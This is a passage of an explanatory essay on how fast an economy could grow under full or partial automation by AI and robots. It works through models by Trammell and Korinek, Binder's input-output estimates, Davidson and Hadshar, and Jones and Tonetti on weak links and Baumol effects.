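At the other extreme, each AI worker might need the full $424,000 of equipment. A worker and its equipment would then cost $439,000 and, at the rough ratio used above, produce about $141,000 a year. With 25 percent reinvestment and 5 percent wear, the economy would grow by 3 percent a year, even with very cheap AI workers. Most of the difference between 3 and 30 percent growth therefore comes from how much less equipment AI workers need than people do. The amount they need probably lies between these extremes and differs greatly between office work and construction.

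Machines can also replace workers profitably while the economy is growing at a modest rate, long before they are cheap enough to cause explosive growth. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, wages rise as ordinary technology improves, until firms do better by building robots than by adding equipment for people. If capital earns a third of income, this happens once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. With $424,000 of equipment per worker, a robot that did everything a person does and lasted as long as other equipment would be worth buying for less than about $850,000. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable even if their design never improves.

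### Changing what the economy makes

The ratio of one third is an average over the whole economy. Much of the capital in that average is houses, roads and offices, which don't make machines. An economy that put more of its investment into factories might therefore expand faster than the average suggests.

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson says that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the slow growth of the workforce keeps economies from expanding that fast. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

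A factory can turn out goods worth as much as its own equipment within weeks partly because other firms supply the metal, parts and power. Doubling the whole economy every month would mean doubling the mines and power stations every month too. In the AK model, this requires each unit of capital to produce more than eight times its value in a year, about 25 times what it produces now, even if people consumed nothing. Hanson's argument gives good reason to expect hardware to grow faster once factories no longer depend on scarce workers, but it is much weaker support for a doubling time of a month.

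If the economy shifts towards making machines, hardware could also grow much faster than living standards. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines alone make new machines, while consumer goods still need people. In their version, the growth rate of consumption equals the growth rate of capital multiplied by capital's share in making consumer goods. If that share is one third and the number of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. If machines and people substitute for each other less easily than this version assumes, the limited number of workers holds consumption back even while the number of machines grows.

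Land and other natural resources are harder to multiply than machines or AI workers, but Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources at under 5 percent. They find that with a land share of 5 percent, replacing workers raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold for a given pace of technical progress. Progress of 1 percent a year would support annual growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when labour is fixed.

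But the economy would take a long time to reach that rate. If it started out reinvesting 25 percent of its output, losing 5 percent of its capital to wear each year and producing one third of a unit of output a year per unit of capital, and technology improved by 1 percent a year, it would need more than a century to reach 12 percent growth. A high long-run rate in such a model is therefore weak evidence that growth would be rapid soon after automation. Rapid growth that early would require output per unit of capital to jump at the outset, or technology to improve much faster.

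### When machines can make more machines

The AK model assumes that machines can reproduce themselves. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) work out when that is true in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*. In their model, industries combine machines with tasks that either people or robots perform. They assume that robots can technically do every task but may do some so badly that using robots for those tasks is never profitable. Their self-replication condition is that, when machines are cheap enough, making one unit of robot work takes less than one unit of robot work.

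They illustrate this with an industry in which machines and tasks are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Let ν be the amount of task work that one unit of robot work can do. However many machines the industry has, one unit of task work can produce at most two units of new robot work, so one unit of robot work can produce at most 2ν. If ν is 0.4, each unit of robot work produces at most 0.8 units of new robot work. Robot production then dwindles without people, and the economy has no long-run growth. If ν is 0.6, the limit is 1.2 units, and robots can in principle keep multiplying.

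If machines and tasks can be substituted for each other easily enough that the elasticity is one or more, the condition holds however badly robots perform, because enough machinery can make up for poor work. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has an elasticity of exactly one, so it can't be used to test whether robots are good enough to reproduce themselves. At lower elasticities, robot quality matters more. When production requires machines and tasks in fixed proportions, the condition holds only if ν exceeds 1.

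Ray and Mookherjee prove that if robots meet the condition and some households are patient enough to keep investing, income per person grows without limit, even with no technical progress. Robots come to do nearly all the work in every industry that keeps growing. Some industries can lag behind, but the robots, at least one essential kind of machine, and any robots needed to make them must all be producible without people. If only people could repair the robots that assemble other robots, the number of repairers would eventually limit how many robots and machines could be made.

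The proof shows that growth continues, but it doesn't show that growth is fast. Just above the threshold, robots are still very expensive. In the example with an elasticity of one half, a unit of fully automated robot work costs as much as renting 66 units of machinery when ν is 0.6, and about 6 units when ν is 1. At the higher price, households may have little reason to invest in robots. An economy could therefore pass the threshold as robots steadily improve, without a sudden jump in growth, which is consistent with part of Vinding's view.

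The condition also helps explain why growth still depends on the supply of workers after two centuries of automation. People have continued to do some of the work of making, installing and repairing the machines.

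## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Estimates based on averages for the whole economy put the growth of self-reproducing machines anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent a year. Narrowing that range requires tracing each product back through its suppliers, since a robot factory needs steel, and a steelworks needs ore, electricity and machinery. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) did this in 2026 in a series that opens with *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AI systems and robots do all the work while every industry keeps its present methods, so his main results describe pure scaling-based growth.

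### A two-industry example

Binder's data come from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. An entry might give the value of the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

The calculation is easiest to follow with two industries. Suppose an economy has 150 identical machines, some making steel and the rest making machines. Each steelmaking machine produces 80 tonnes of steel a year. Each of the others builds one new machine a year, using 40 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

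If 50 machines make steel, they produce 4,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the other 100 to build 100 new machines. Fifteen machines wear out, so the economy gains 85, or 57 percent. Any other split gives slower growth. With 75 machines in each industry, half the steel goes unused and the gain is 40 percent. With only 20 machines making steel, there is enough steel for 40 new machines, and the gain is 17 percent.

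The self-reproduction rate of this economy is therefore 0.57 a year. New machines start work before the year is over, so growth compounds continuously, and after a year the stock is e^0.57 = 1.77 times as large. It doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.57 = 1.2 years. Binder states all his rates as continuously compounded rates. The 30 percent threshold for explosive growth is 0.26 when expressed this way.

With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

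x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the part that other industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. The self-reproduction rate is the highest g that the equation allows when every industry grows at the same rate. Reaching it requires one particular mix of industries, like the two-to-one split in the example.

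### The result for 398 industries

Binder applied this to 2017 US tables, which divide the economy into 398 industries. If labour were free and factories kept their ordinary hours, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

He then added robots and computers as two further industries to account for their cost. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and can do the thinking for about 130 people, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. These costs lower the rate only to 0.56, so the economy grows 75 percent a year and doubles in 1.2 years. If plants ran day and night except for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, the rate would be 0.79 and the economy would double in under 11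 months. The rate would be 1.26 if every plant ran every hour of the week, which no real factory can do.

A $30,000 robot that works nonstop at $30 an hour earns back its cost in six weeks. The stock of robots can't double that quickly, though, because more robots also need more factories, metal and power stations. On the fastest-growing path, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent, while construction's share rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent and machinery's from 1.1 to 17.1 percent.

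This mix explains much of the gap between Binder's result and the 28 percent that the simpler AK model gave with full reinvestment. The AK model used an average that included houses. Binder counts about $34 trillion of productive capital, including roads and water systems, which is roughly half the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used for all American capital.

The cost of robots and chips matters more than Binder suggests. In his later essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) writes that a tenfold rise in this cost would make no significant difference. But in his table, the continuous growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33, or from 75 to 39 percent a year. Growth would still be explosive, but the economy would take 2.1 years to double. A robot body that cost $100,000 and worked at a third of human speed would cost about ten times as much per unit of work as the one in his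 central case. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so computing could also turn out to be more than ten times as expensive.

### Dollars in place of tonnes

The tables are in dollars, which Binder treats as a stand-in for physical quantities. If every industry made one product, the choice of units wouldn't affect the growth rate. But real industries make thousands of products, and the data on equipment cover only about 70 broad groups, so different kinds of factories share the same figure for capital per dollar of output. A narrow bottleneck, such as leading-edge chips, could go unnoticed within a large industry that looks easy to expand.

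Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for the United States and other countries, using international tables that distinguish 45 industries. He excluded Britain and Ireland, whose data are faulty, and found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. The American result therefore isn't a quirk of one country's statistics, and coarser tables seem to lower the rate slightly. But all these calculations use the same method, so comparing them can't reveal an error in it.

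One such error may come from how statisticians value old equipment. They count a half-worn lathe as less capital than a new one, even if it cuts as much metal. In an economy that doubled every year, nearly all equipment would be new, so each unit of output might need more capital than the tables imply.

Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy's production methods and mix of industries changed fairly little in those five years. Binder's estimate assumes that the inputs each industry needs per unit of output stay the same while machinery's share of total output rises sixteenfold.

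He also measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machines become very cheap, doubling their number adds less and less to GDP at current prices. The rate of 0.56 is therefore a forecast of growth in steel, factories and robots, and measured GDP might grow much more slowly.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid expansion would force mining companies to use poorer deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. The typical new ore would contain about 0.37 percent copper instead of today's 0.5 percent, and each tonne of metal would require 1.4 times as much mining equipment. In an economy ten times today's size, each tonne would require 3.3 times as much equipment as today. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and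 extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

Copper is the most difficult of the common metals to supply, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. A fully automated economy would need far more iron than copper, and iron is abundant. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Because metal mining is a small part of the economy, this conclusion should hold even if the estimates for individual metals contain fairly large errors.

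Oil is a tighter limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, slightly less than people have already extracted. Doubling the world's capital stock with present methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and multiplying it by five would use more than remains. Natural gas would last longer, and there is enough coal for many doublings, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

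An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear power need more capital per unit of electricity. With plants running at emergency rates and the costs expected for 2030, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for today's fuels. Four hours of storage would not power factories through the night, so a mostly solar economy would need more batteries or have to leave machines idle.

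The headline estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines all these drags. It allows for both poor ores and the move away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital needed in mining and drilling, which lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. This allowance is much too small if the economy actually stops burning fossil fuels. For that case, Binder gives a doubling time closer to two years than to one.

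### Waiting for buildings

Construction delays matter more when an economy grows quickly. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year, steel and concrete that sit in an unfinished building for a year could have more than doubled in value elsewhere. In Binder's calculation, an average wait of L years multiplies the effective cost of a building by e^(gL), where g is the growth rate. Longer waits reduce growth, which lowers this multiplier, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the multiplier are consistent.

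The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If plants run at emergency rates, an average wait of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. Waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lower it to 0.46. Even then, with building projects taking four years, the economy would double every 18 months.

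### Saving and consumption

The rates so far assume that people consume nothing. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard model of saving, in which

growth rate = (self-reproduction rate − ρ) ÷ η.

The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they grow richer. His illustration corresponds to a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. If the self-reproduction rate is 0.45, the economy grows at (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.23 a year.

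The table adds one drag at a time, with doubling times in brackets.

| Assumption added | Ordinary plant hours | Emergency plant hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining and drilling need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 year) |
| Equipment waits one month, buildings six | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
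| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The bottom row is the most realistic, and its rates are close to the threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent a year. A rate of 0.23 means growth of 26 percent a year, and 0.32 means 38 percent. Even 26 percent is about eight times the present growth rate of the world economy. But Binder's calculation supports growth of a few tens of percent a year much more strongly than it supports yearly doublings.

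Other models also differ most on saving. In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, annual growth is either 11.7 percent or 2.2 percent depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*.

Some critics doubt that anyone would want so many goods, and firms build factories only if they expect to sell the output. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, so a lack of demand is unlikely to stop the first few. For growth beyond that, he relies mainly on rivalry between countries. If two countries start out equal, with a self-reproduction rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the industry of the second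 after two years. Countries that feared each other might keep building for that reason alone. This is plausible for governments in an arms race, but it is a guess about politics that the tables can't support.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy produces a mix of goods far from the one that would let it grow fastest. Like the two-industry economy with only 20 machines making steel, it produces too little of what expansion requires. To reach the fastest-growing mix, the United States would have to raise machinery from about 1% of its output to about 17%.

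Binder first gives a simple estimate of how long this takes. Investors divert a share s of the economy's output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. If the economy needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the new sector is as large as the old economy after

ln(1 + gκ/s) ÷ g years.

With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, diverting 13 percent of output, about the share Americans now invest in physical capital, gives 4.5 years. Diverting only 0.1 percent gives 12.5 years, so cutting investment 130-fold less than triples the time. If the automated sector can grow without outside help, a small group of determined investors could start the process.

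Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries. In it, a planner keeps everyone's consumption at its present level and puts the rest of the economy's output into growth as quickly as each industry's capacity allows. He measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

| Scenario | Output of utilities doubles after | Quadruples after | Reaches eight times after |
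|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, ordinary plant hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing cost money, ordinary hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing cost money, emergency hours | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

A first doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of 17 or 18 percent a year. Energy supply would therefore grow more slowly than the explosive rate for the first few years after full automation, though machinery and metals could double within months because they start from so little. The second doubling takes only 1.9 years in the same scenario, because by then the economy has most of the factories it lacked at the start.

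Construction delays lengthen these times considerably. With emergency hours, half of output saved and half a year between investment and use, utilities take 4.3 years to double instead of 2.6. With 30 percent saved and a one-year delay, they take 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, since the capital-goods industries can't absorb the money any faster. Converting existing buildings and machines would shorten the doubling time by a few months at most, because most of them are already in use and some, such as houses, are poorly suited to making things like steel.

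The model has planners who know that the boom will last and order steelworks before the machine builders need the steel, which is a generous assumption. Private investors would have to guess whether it would last, and a steel company that expanded for a boom that then stalled could go bankrupt. Binder expects high prices to coordinate investment instead, as investors outbid one another for machinery and construction workers and idle factories return to production. Prices do coordinate investment, but usually with delays and mistakes. The model also starts with automation already working in every industry, although Binder points out that firms may have begun shifting towards capital goods by then. His estimate of four or five years is better read as what a well-run economy could achieve than as a forecast.

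### Changing how industries produce

All of this assumes today's production methods, which firms chose when labour was expensive and capital cheap. In a later part of the series, Binder asks what would happen if firms chose their methods again, still without new inventions. A company without employees needs no offices or payroll department. Buildings and machines could be less durable, since a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. Firms could also go back to methods that use more labour and less equipment.

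Binder calculates that the rate at which the American economy could reproduce itself, if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Over that period firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital used to make each tonne of steel. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill run as it was in 1947, with many workers and little machinery, could be the better investment.

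Building faster and dropping offices and other things that exist only for human workers gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year. The other changes raise it to about 1.3 or 1.4, and letting firms also choose from old production methods raises it to between 1.7 and 1.8. Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

This estimate is much weaker than the first one. No company has run a factory in the way he describes, and the figures for how flimsy each kind of equipment could be are guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude rather than measurements. He could compare old and new methods for only 97 of the 398 industries. He also assumes that regulation adds no delay. The direction of the effect is convincing, because firms do change their methods when prices change, but its size is very uncertain.

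In the last step of the series, Binder asks what better technology might allow, looking only at energy. He designs a solar grid for rapid reproduction, with thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. Even counting the factories that make it, such a grid could double in roughly ten days to a month. It would need a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, so a grid that can double in weeks doesn't show that an economy can. It does suggest that energy need not prevent the monthly doublings Hanson imagines.

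### Robots that pay for themselves

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives a cruder but similar estimate. It puts the first doubling time for self-reproducing robots at roughly one year, compared with a recent doubling time of six years, also assuming present physical technology.

Their first method compares the value that American manufacturers add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion with $5.4 trillion of capital, so the capital took about two years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could shorten this by a factor of two to four. The second method calculates how long a single robot would take to pay for itself. If it costs $100,000 and does six times the work of an employee who earns $40,000 a year, the answer is five months.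 But that price is based on spreading the cost of a factory over about ten years, and a robot population that doubled every few months would constantly need new factories. Including the cost of these factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI lowers it to about one year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method and put less weight on the second. They also end their discussion of real-world conditions with a vaguer range, "on the order of a few years".

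They make a bolder estimate for the period before robots arrive, that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by giving each worker instructions through a headset or phone. In their estimate, better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. But Binder later estimated that bringing average plants up to the best standard of management would raise productivity by little more than a tenth, because much of the difference between plants comes from location, pricing and measurement error. Whatever its size, the gain would be a one-time rise in output.

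Forethought goes beyond Binder's central calculation by expecting growth to accelerate. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same resources make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles. Estimates for chemicals, energy and electrical goods imply that production must double between one and ten times to halve the cost. For the whole economy, it must double about three times. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

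Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. After 5.25 years there are 512 times as many robots, and in theory the number becomes infinite at six years. This growth is hyperbolic, and it comes entirely from applying the learning curve repeatedly.

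The argument has two weaknesses. Costs in these industries fell partly because of research done while production grew, so higher production alone may not cut them as much. Growth in the number of robots also depends on the mines, power stations and factories behind it. Makers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the note appeared, and they could double that number many times without doubling anything else in the economy. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that whichever kind of capital improves most slowly could hold back the rest. Their claim that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks rests on comparisons with fruit flies and rats, which show at most that physics allows it.

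### The assumption of full automation

Every estimate in this section assumes that full automation has already happened. One reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. That seems right, and Binder partly agrees. He writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen.

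Full automation is a somewhat less demanding assumption than it sounds. A self-reproducing economy needs machines that can mine, build, smelt and assemble, but it doesn't need machines that can practise law or look after children. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone else could move to that task.

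Today's robots are far from Binder's central case. *What work can robots do?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, finds that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Anthropic also finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't, close to the rate at which Jones and Tonetti found machines taking over the remaining human tasks. Binder expects advanced AI to break the trend by supplying the skill that robots lack, while mass production brings the price of their bodies down to that of a cheap car.

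In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they are extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and find 4 or 5 percent more reasonable. Much of the disagreement is about when full automation will arrive. If it came in 2040, Binder's first doubling of electricity would fall in the mid-2040s, after their forecast ends. If it came in 2030 and factories expanded as his planner would have them, their forecast and Binder's estimate could not both be right.

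## How growth changes when only some tasks are automated

Until all tasks are automated, how fast the economy can grow depends on the share of tasks that machines do and on how far plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work.

### A formula for partial automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira that is favourable to growth. In this model,

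Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f).

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that are automated. One percent more machines raises output by about f percent, so adding machines raises output more when machines do more of the tasks. The growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology, plus f times the growth rate of machines, plus (1 − f) times the growth rate of the workforce. If the workforce is fixed, the last term is zero.

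If people reinvest a constant share of output, machines and output end up growing at the same rate. (If output grew faster for a while, investment would rise relative to the stock of machines, and the stock would catch up.) Call this shared rate G and the growth rate of technology g. Then

G = g + f × G, which gives G = g ÷ (1 − f).

The division by 1 − f comes from repeated reinvestment. When technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, which eventually lets the economy add 1 percent more machines. Those machines raise output by another f percent, which leads to f percent more machines, and so on. The total gain in output is 1 + f + f² + …, or 1/(1 − f) percent. This is about 1.5 percent when the automated share f is 0.35 and 10 percent when it is 0.9, because the later rounds shrink more slowly.

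Automating a larger share of tasks raises the growth rate because technology improves every year, and each improvement raises output by more when more tasks are automated. If technology stood still, automating more tasks would raise output once, and growth would then stop.

| Automated share f | Long-run growth if technology improves 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
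| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 100% |
| 1 | no finite value |

When f reaches 1, the equation becomes G = g + G, which has no solution if technology is improving. The economy then follows the AK model with improving machines. Its growth rate is g + s × A − d, which keeps rising as A rises but need not start high. With the rough values used earlier for reinvestment (s), output per unit of capital (A) and wear (d), growth would be 4.3 percent at first and 12.7 percent after 70 years.

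Growth also takes a long time to reach the other long-run rates in the table. Suppose the automated share jumped from 0.35 to 0.9 in an economy with the same rough values, and output per machine did not change at the moment of the jump. Growth would rise immediately from 2.2 to 4 percent, but would reach only 6.3 percent after 50 years and 8 percent after a century.

### The formula against the record

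A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't fit the past. In this model, f is also capital's share of income, meaning the share that goes to the owners of machines. The automated share of American business tasks has risen from 33 to 81 percent since 1950. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, that rise should have lifted long-run growth from 1.5 to 5.3 percent and capital's share of income to 81 percent. But growth did not rise, and Jones and Tonetti put capital's share at 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023.

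One way to fix the model, which Aghion and his co-authors credit to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is to assume that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. The automated share of tasks then stays constant, and so does the growth rate. Aghion and his co-authors instead change the model's assumption about how easily tasks can substitute for one another.

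### Weak links

Zeira's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that enough work on one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Most production doesn't work this way. A carmaker, for example, can't make up for a shortage of wheels by fitting more engines.

If a product needs two equally important tasks and machines speed up only one, the other task limits output, and the limit is tighter when the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is lower. With an elasticity of one, doing the first task 100 times as fast raises output tenfold, and the possible gain has no limit. With an elasticity of one half, the same speed-up multiplies output by 1.98, and even infinite speed only doubles it. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite speed adds 35 percent. If the tasks can't replace each other at all, speeding up one of them adds nothing.

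Aghion and colleagues show that, with an elasticity below one, automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy settles into steady growth. In their simulation, machines end up doing almost everything, but their owners receive only about a third of all income. What machines make becomes cheap, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on it, as they have on food since farming was mechanised, and a growing share on the slow, expensive tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. This model fits steady growth and a stable capital share much better than Zeira's does.

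A weak link can be a machine rather than a person. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics left little room to make power stations more efficient. If every task needs electricity, even an economy without workers could grow only as fast as its power supply. But thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations, not their number, and Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, the economy could still expand by adding more machines.

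The evidence favours an elasticity below one, but the exact value is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in one review of the literature, while other studies they cite find 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. All these studies measure substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti regard as an upper limit on substitution between tasks, because firms can also change which tasks they automate. They also note that the share of American business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

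Weak links limit how much output rises when only some tasks are automated. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all of that work at infinite speed, output would rise by 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. Infinitely productive machines in all office and other cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 18 percent with 0.3. These calculations understate the eventual gain because they hold everything else fixed, leaving out what the displaced workers would do next and any new machines that the extra output would pay for.

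### Where the gains from automation come from

Jones and Tonetti argue that automation has mattered, despite the strong effect of weak links, because machines improve faster than people. A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings grow as the machine improves relative to the worker. Jones and Tonetti find that in American private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. At that pace, a machine's productivity relative to a worker's doubles in 20 years.

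The gap is at least 3 points in every sector they study. It is 3.2 points in agriculture, 5.5 in motor vehicles and 9.5 in computers. Growth in total factor productivity is then

improvement from people and other sources + capital's share of income × the gap.

For private business since 1950, this is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all of the growth comes from the second term, which is the contribution of machines. If machines had never taken on new tasks, their share of income would have shrunk, which would have reduced that contribution and eliminated most of the growth.

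The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Jones and Tonetti reported a gap of at least 5 points in January 2026, assuming an elasticity of 0.5, and at least 3 points in March, assuming 0.3. They also have to assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research. They run the simulation twice, once with the historical record of private business and once with the computer industry's.

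In the private-business simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. The simulation has three alternative endings, in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so at this pace of automation, whether the last tasks can be automated makes little difference to growth this century.

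The computer-industry simulation applies the 9.5-point gap found in computers to the whole economy. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3, so their results differ because of how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

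A rough test shows how the two forces combine. In the version of the model where the human share shrinks towards zero, growth eventually explodes if this number is above 1:

(yearly improvement of people + pace of automation ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ initial growth rate.

The pace of automation is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year and that total output initially grows by 3 percent. At private business's pace of 1.7 percent, the result is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or 0.98. At the 4 percent pace of computers, it is 2.1. Growth eventually explodes in the model if the result is above 1, which requires a pace of just under 1.8 percent. A small error in measuring past automation could therefore change whether growth explodes, but it would hardly change the forecast for the next few decades, because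 growth accelerates very slowly when the result is close to 1.

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Critics think the private-business record is the wrong guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas investors would direct it at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. He also suggests adding digital workers that an economy can build through investment, since AI already works somewhat like a digital worker in software engineering. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

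### One task in twenty

Suppose each unit of a product requires 20 tasks, and 100 workers make it, with five on each task. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do any amount of them. If all 100 workers can move to the last task, it gets 20 times as many workers as before, and output rises twentyfold, as Binder argued. After that, no workers are left to move, so output can grow only as fast as the workforce grows or people get better at the last task.

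The figure of twenty depends on assumptions about whether workers move and about the elasticity. The table shows the factor by which output increases in the simplest model when machines do unlimited work on 19 of every 20 tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers do nothing else | Displaced workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

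Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the middle column, and Erdil and Besiroglu's gives the right-hand one. Both formulas give twentyfold only if one is used with an elasticity of one half and no movement of workers, and the other with full movement of workers and no substitution.

Several things would make the real gain smaller than the right-hand column suggests. Not every displaced office worker can become an electrician. Machines can also do only so much work, and Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times today's input to each task, output can rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. In the example, people start out doing every task, but by Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81 percent of tasks in American business. If people's share fell from 19 to 5 percent of all tasks, each remaining task would get only 3.8 times as many workers. The twentyfold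 figure applies only if people keep one in twenty of the tasks they do now.

Those who doubt explosive growth see the gain, whatever its size, as the most that partial automation can deliver. In Jones and Tonetti's account, if people keep 5 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night.

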